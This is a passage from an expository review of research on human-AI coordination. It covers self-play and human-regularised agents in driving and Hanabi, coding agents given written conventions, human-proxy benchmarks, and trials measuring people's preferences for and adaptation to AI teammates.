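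Collecting 240,000 games is impractical for most tasks. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much a simulated driver needs. They trained an imitation on different amounts of recorded driving, then trained agents by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years. The agents gained a point for reaching their destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. An extra penalty applied when they gave a low probability to what the imitation would do. (This measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, so the exact solution differs, but the purpose is the same.)

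The researchers tested each agent among replays of real drivers. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of tests. Training with 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and 30 hours gave no further improvement. A model that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, caused a collision in 1.6 per cent of tests. The agents trained with human data kept longer distances and gave way at junctions, and their trips took 64 time steps on average, compared with 38 for agents trained without it. They also left the road more often, in 1.4 per cent of tests compared with 0.6 per cent.

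Agents given ten minutes of data caused fewer collisions than agents given none, but were involved in more collisions overall. The other drivers were replayed from recordings and couldn't react, so the tests show that an agent fits into recorded traffic, but not that a driver beside it could tell what it was about to do.

### Conventions given in words

People and agents can also learn a convention by reading about it. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used a language model, instead of imitation, to determine which actions fitted a written instruction. People coordinated better with the resulting Hanabi agents when they knew the instruction too.

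In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play Hanabi with independently written partners, as in their Overcooked tests. In one condition, each model also received the first level of the H-group conventions, a written system that human Hanabi players use, with worked examples. The researchers tested the programs with a bot that members of the Hanabi community had written to follow these conventions, and with human proxies. The table includes an off-belief learning agent for comparison.

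| Agent | With its own copy | With other runs | With the convention bot | With the human proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 | 19.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules of the game only | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rules of the game only | 19.69 | 19.43 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
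| GPT-6 Astra, with written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 19.98 | 17.87 |

Once Claude Fable 5.1 had the document, its programs scored close to the 21.05 that the bot averages with a copy of itself. The off-belief agent does about as well with the human proxies as Claude Fable 5.1's programs do, but it can hardly play with the bot. A good score with one human-like partner is evidently weak evidence of a good score with another.

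The document did not clearly help with the human proxies. Claude Fable 5.1's average with them fell by about a point and GPT-6 Astra's rose by about as much, but both changes could be due to chance. The instructions told the models to expect partners who followed the same conventions, and the people in the proxies' training data did not necessarily follow them.

Using the document also took ability. When programs played with their own copies, the document lowered the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna's programs from 13.8 to 1.5 and that of Claude Sonnet 5's programs from 16.8 to 11.5. But when Claude Sonnet 5's programs played with the bot, it raised their score from 6.0 to 12.8. A convention applied incorrectly may be worse than none, since a player who mistakes a warning for an invitation to play can quickly lose the game.

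Models that could apply the written conventions made moves that self-play had not produced. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs started a finesse (a hint that gets the next player to play an unhinted card first) in 0.35 per cent of the situations that allowed one, and never completed it. With the written conventions, they started one in 43 per cent of these situations and completed it in 32 per cent. The convention bot completed one in 48 per cent.

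### Training a network to follow the program

Even with the conventions, the programs scored two or three points less with their own copies than trained neural networks do. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that keeps track of everything a long game has revealed. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, can learn this over billions of steps of practice, but it can't read a document. The researchers therefore combined the two by training a network in self-play to minimise

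L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ · L_CE(θ),

L_CE(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a_code | history).

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. L_SP falls as the network scores higher when playing with a copy of itself. At every turn, the program works out the action it would take, a_code, and L_CE is large when the network gives that action a low probability. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so if the network gives the program's action a probability of 50 per cent, this adds 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 to the loss. At 5 per cent, it adds 0.60. The network can still favour a different action where that raises the score enough.

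This is human-regularised learning, but with a program instead of a model trained to imitate people. It requires no new recordings of people, because the network learns the conventions from the document and the code.

| Network | With its own copy | With other runs | With the convention bot | With the human proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
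| The same, following GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 | 21.75 |
| The same, following Claude Fable 5.1's program | 24.31 | 23.98 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

The first row uses the same learning method without a program, so the comparison isolates the program's effect fairly well. Following the program lowered the score by about 0.2 points when the network played with its own copy, but raised it by 10 with the human proxies and 17 with the bot. A hybrid paired with the bot scored higher than two copies of the bot. The hybrids were also better partners for the proxies than the programs they had learned from, which suggests that weak play, rather than unfamiliar conventions, caused part of the programs' trouble.

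### What the models knew already

The H-group conventions are public, so the models could have learned them from their training data. To check whether they had, Chirra and colleagues asked four models 12 questions about what the conventions are and 12 about how to apply them in worked examples. Another language model marked the answers. The models earned 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recall and 42 to 75 per cent on the worked examples.

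This helps to explain why Claude Fable 5.1's programs already scored 14.87 with the bot when the model had only the game's rules. Giving the model the document still raised the score by more than five points, perhaps because recalling a convention is easier than using it correctly in every situation. But the experiment can't show how well a model would do from a document alone. A stricter test would use a newly invented system of conventions and a bot written to follow it. An organisation's own working habits would be closer to such a system than to Hanabi's conventions.

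### The costs of fitting in

Anchoring an agent to human conventions can lower its score when it plays with a copy of itself, although the hybrids show that the drop can be small. A larger drop matters only if the agent would otherwise have partners who know its private conventions, since a person couldn't earn those extra points with it anyway.

Human errors are a more lasting problem. Hu and colleagues imitated human games that averaged 15.88 points out of 25, and didn't filter out the bad ones. The penalty lets the agent drop errors it can recognise as serious, but this requires accurate estimates of value, and minor bad habits remain. The penalty also discourages the agent from suggesting a better convention. In the three-action example, the private code would earn 22 points with a partner who knew it, but an agent at the moderate setting would still usually give the ordinary hint. For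 repeated games, Hu and colleagues propose adapting the penalty to the individual player.

Different groups of people can also have incompatible conventions. The experts in the Hanabi trial mostly play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data, which may be why neither agent was as good a partner for them as a fellow expert. An agent that imitates everybody blends these groups' conventions, while one that follows a written system suits only people who use that system. An agent in an office would also have to choose between the habits of people in general and those of one team, and would still have to find out which team it had joined.

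Many tasks have no written system of conventions. Few families write down who moves aside in the kitchen, and colleagues often can't describe habits they follow without thinking. Recordings of people doing the task can help, but it is hard to predict how many are needed. Half an hour of recordings was enough for a simulated driver, which mainly had to learn pace and distance, but Hanabi has many more rules that apply only in particular situations. Dizdarević and colleagues call for new methods that make better use of limited human data.

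An agent that already shares people's conventions loses fewer points when it starts working with a new person, so it has one less reason to keep working with copies of itself. But if it picks partners by points per hour, it could still prefer another program to a slower or less capable person.

The results with written conventions come entirely from bots and human proxies. Bots don't forget rules or apply them less reliably as the number of rules grows. Chirra and colleagues caution against treating their scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the proxies still need to be validated in direct play between humans and AI.

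## What tests with real people show

Most of the scores so far come from programs that played with other programs. Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers usually run them last, if at all. Tests range from cheap ones that provide little evidence about people to expensive ones that provide more.

| Test partner | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
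| A copy of the agent | The agent can do the task with a partner who shares all its habits | Whether anyone else can follow those habits |
| Separately trained agents | The habits don't depend on a single training run | Whether people share them |
| A human proxy | The agent fits the recorded habits of one group of people | How people learn, tire or lose patience |
| People, for one session | Strangers can work with the agent straight away | What changes with practice |
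| The same people, for weeks | Results and opinions hold up, or improve, with use | Whether other people and tasks would give the same result |

An agent can come first when tested with a copy of itself and last when tested with people. Suppose everybody in a town goes to Luigi's. Over ten evenings, an agent that always goes to Fabio's scores 10 with its copy, while the forgetful diner scores 8.1 with its own. With the townspeople, the forgetful diner scores 9 and the Fabio's agent scores 0.

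Real agents show the same reversal. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for Hanabi programs. One self-play agent averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself and 9.2 with people. The hand-written program Intentional averaged 12.6 with copies and 15.0 with people. The experiments used different decks and players, so small differences in score mean little, but these differences are large.

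### A benchmark built from recorded games

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, or AH2AC2, is a public benchmark that tests Hanabi agents with human proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They first trained networks to imitate the players, but these networks broke down in situations the recorded players had rarely met. When copies of the same network played three-player games together, they scored zero about 71 per cent of the time.

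The researchers then improved the networks through human-regularised self-play, and the share of three-player games that scored zero fell to 0.3 per cent. The resulting two-player proxies still predict a person's exact move 63 per cent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the imitations did. They also give hints about as often as people do, and have about as much information about the cards they play.

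Entrants can't download the proxies. They register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games over the internet, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. They may train on 3,079 released games. An optional second part measures how well the agent predicts moves in human games it has not seen. These were some of the first two-player results:

| Agent | Average score with the proxies | Prediction error (lower is better) |
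|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation improved by human-regularised self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Plain imitation of the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Plain imitation was the best method for predicting people but the worst for playing with the proxies. The off-belief agent had the best score without using any human data.

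A score like this depends on the proxy. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 16.76 with the proxy in the 2021 experiments, over four points less. The AH2AC2 proxies also represent only players who follow the H-group conventions, as all the recorded players do. The released two-player games average 23.4 points and none scored below 13, so they contain little of the poor play that a beginner's partner would have to handle. A proxy reacts to what happens during a game, but it doesn't learn from a misunderstanding before the next game, as a person would.

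### Whether clones keep human conventions

A proxy can resemble people on average and still lack some of their conventions. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal trained two clones of the same design in the same way, one on 1,700 of the released human games and the other, as a control, on a similar number of games by level 5 off-belief agents. Each clone played so badly with a copy of itself that nearly every game scored zero, so the researchers paired each with a level 5 agent for 500 games and examined only the clone's plays.

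The human clone kept the most common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about that card, its convention gap was +59.9 points, slightly higher than level 5's +56.8. In the situations where people differ most from the agents, its gap was below zero, so its plays failed more often than would be expected from the hints' literal meaning.

| Card played | People | Clone of people |
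|---|---|---|
| After a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| After a rank hint about a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | +43.2 | −17.6 |

When the clone played an unhinted newest card, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time. Fukushima and Puphal attribute the losses to the rarity of such plays, since each kind of unhinted play makes up only about 1 per cent of the training data. The control clone had as little data but reproduced the overall pattern of its own source well.

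The choice of partner could also explain the human clone's failure. Level 5 agents hardly ever use the finesse, so a clone that had learned to answer one correctly would fail with a partner that never intended one. The control doesn't rule this out, because it learned from games played by the same agents it was paired with. Testing the human clone with a bot that follows the H-group conventions would help separate the two explanations.

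Fukushima and Puphal did not test the AH2AC2 proxies, which were trained on far more games and then by self-play. Rare conventions may survive at that scale. In the control series, the correlation between clone and source rose from 0.84 to 0.97 as the number of games grew from 1,858 to 20,000. Still, a developer who relies on a proxy should check whether it has the conventions that matter, because a close average match doesn't show whether it does.

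### Similar scores, different opinions

In the 2021 trial by Siu and colleagues, 29 adults played Hanabi with two partners. One was SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions, and the other was a learned Other-Play agent. After a practice game, participants played three games with each, in varying order and without knowing which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

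Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. They were split on the eighth question, about which agent caused more mental work. Three players reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

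The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

A pair's Hanabi score may not match how much players like their partner, because the score depends on both players and the deal, whereas players judge their partner by individual moves. Players remember a senseless discard even if the pair recovers from it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for such moves in a larger trial. Each of 241 people played four games with one agent and four with another, from a set of eight. Players could press a button whenever their partner's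 last move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they questioned a card the agent had played, the agent had enough information to determine that the card would fail.

The pair's score predicted teamwork ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. An agent's average score with unrelated programs did not predict them (0.05). People gave lower ratings to agents that more often discarded cards they had enough information to identify as playable. But this comparison has only seven data points, one per agent, and the agents differ in many other ways, so people may have disliked something else.

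The 2021 preference for SmartBot over Other-Play did not clearly replicate in 2025, when people gave the two similar teamwork ratings. People rated off-belief agents among the highest, so they don't reject learned partners in general. The 2021 preference may therefore be specific to that trial, but both trials support the finding that score and people's opinion of their partner are only weakly linked.

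*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) develops questionnaires for judging partners more systematically. Among other tests, 94 students played two Hanabi games each with another person, a rule-based program and a learned agent. The questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. However, just before answering, the students found out whether their partner had been human, which may have influenced their ratings. The learned agent had also trained only with the rule-based program, so it poorly represents learned agents in general.

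### Five weeks with the same teammate

All of these trials ended within a few games. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 teams, 48 students in all, who met the same AI teammate in weekly chats of about ten minutes. The teammate, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided when to join in and wrote roughly 30 per cent of the messages. In nine teams, it questioned quick agreement and raised other points of view. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and pointed out overlooked contributions, but was not allowed to propose solutions.

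Students seemed to adjust their language from the first session. They used more social words in replies to the supportive version of the AI than to the questioning one, and the difference did not grow over time. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Students also agreed with the AI less often than with one another and wrote to it less sociably.

Helpfulness ratings varied from week to week. Teams rated the AI more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. Students' trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings. Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session, by a large margin (1.57 standard deviations). Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader".

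Teams' opinions of their own work changed more slowly. At first, teams with the supportive version rated themselves lower than the other teams did on how well members combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. By the last session analysed, they rated themselves higher (p = 0.015 for the difference in trend). Their use of positive words in spoken reflections changed in a similar way. An evaluator who stopped after one session would have judged the supportive version worse on both helpfulness and teamwork, and missed the later reversal in teamwork.

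The reversal doesn't show that the AI helped. Teams that found it less helpful tended to improve more (correlation 0.64), so students may have bonded by working around an annoying teammate. Nixon and colleagues consider both explanations possible. They measured students' impressions and language, not the quality of their solutions.

The study also had practical problems. The researchers revised the AI after the first session, and they left out one session because of a technical fault and another because its instructions were much longer. The four remaining sessions total about 40 minutes of chat. The AI had no memory of individual students from earlier weeks, so any mutual habits that lasted had to come from the students.

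### Who adapts to whom

A good team score can make a program look like a better partner than it is if the person does most of the adjusting. In the card game The Mind, most of the improvement came from people learning the programs' timing.

In the trial by Biswas and colleagues, people rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive than its rival (4.42 against 2.56) and felt less time pressure with it. Their success also rose over five episodes with NestRL but stayed flat with the rival. However, in tests with simulated partners, when the NestRL agent led, the partner adopted its choice of recipe 84 per cent of the time. People may therefore have rated it as adaptive partly because it was easy to follow.

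By replacing one partner at a time, experimenters can better tell whether the person, the agent or both improved. Suppose a new pair scores 40 points at first and 80 after a month. The experimenters then pair the practised person with a reset copy of the agent, and the adapted agent with a new person of similar ability.

| | Reset agent | Adapted agent |
|---|---|---|
| New person | 40 | 45 |
| Practised person | 70 | 80 |

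Of the 40 points gained, 30 come from the person's learning alone, 5 come from the agent's alone, and 5 appear only when both have adapted. Replacing the person would lower the score to 45, while resetting the agent would lower it to 70. Some of the person's 30 points may reflect greater skill at the task, so the experimenters should also test the person with a different agent.

Doing most of the learning isn't worth a person's effort if the next update to the AI makes the habits useless. People may also gain less from practice with an AI than with other people. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams benefited more from experience than teams that included an AI, although both did about equally well on easy tasks.

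### What a decisive test would record

A decisive test would keep each person with one agent until their score stopped rising, and count the rounds this took. Most trials are too short for that. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds of Overcooked, each round with a different agent. The 73 people in the trial by Zhang and colleagues also played only one game with each agent. These trials measure how well people first play with an unfamiliar agent. The planned 100-person landing study, with 20 rounds per agent, comes closer to the decisive test.

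The test should also measure effort, but a questionnaire can mislead. Some players in the 2021 Hanabi trial reported little mental work because they had given up on cooperating with the Other-Play agent. Records of behaviour would help detect this. For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) logged collisions between cooks as well as asking people how well they had coordinated.

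After practice, each person would switch to another agent, and the experimenters would count errors until performance recovered. Hawkins and colleagues did something similar with people, whose descriptions grew longer whenever they switched partners. The table shows how much of this information several studies already provide.

| Study | Practice with one partner | Effort | After a change of partner | Willingness to continue |
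|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues, 2021 | Three games | Workload questionnaire | Scores only | Preferred agent |
| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | Four games | Which agent was easier to work with | Scores only | Preferred agent |
| Biswas and colleagues | Ten episodes | Workload questionnaire | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nixon and colleagues | Four sessions analysed | Not reported | No change | Not reported |
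| Hawkins and colleagues, people only | 16 trials | Length of descriptions | Length and accuracy of descriptions | Not reported |

People's rankings of their partners only partly show whether they would keep working with them. In *CooT* (2025), people ranked their Overcooked partners after each round, but someone can rank an agent first and still prefer to work alone. Experimenters could instead let people choose a partner for further paid games, or play without one where the task allows it. They would have to compare choices made after similar scores, because people may leave for reasons unrelated to the partner. For example, Bard and colleagues noticed that online Hanabi players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible.
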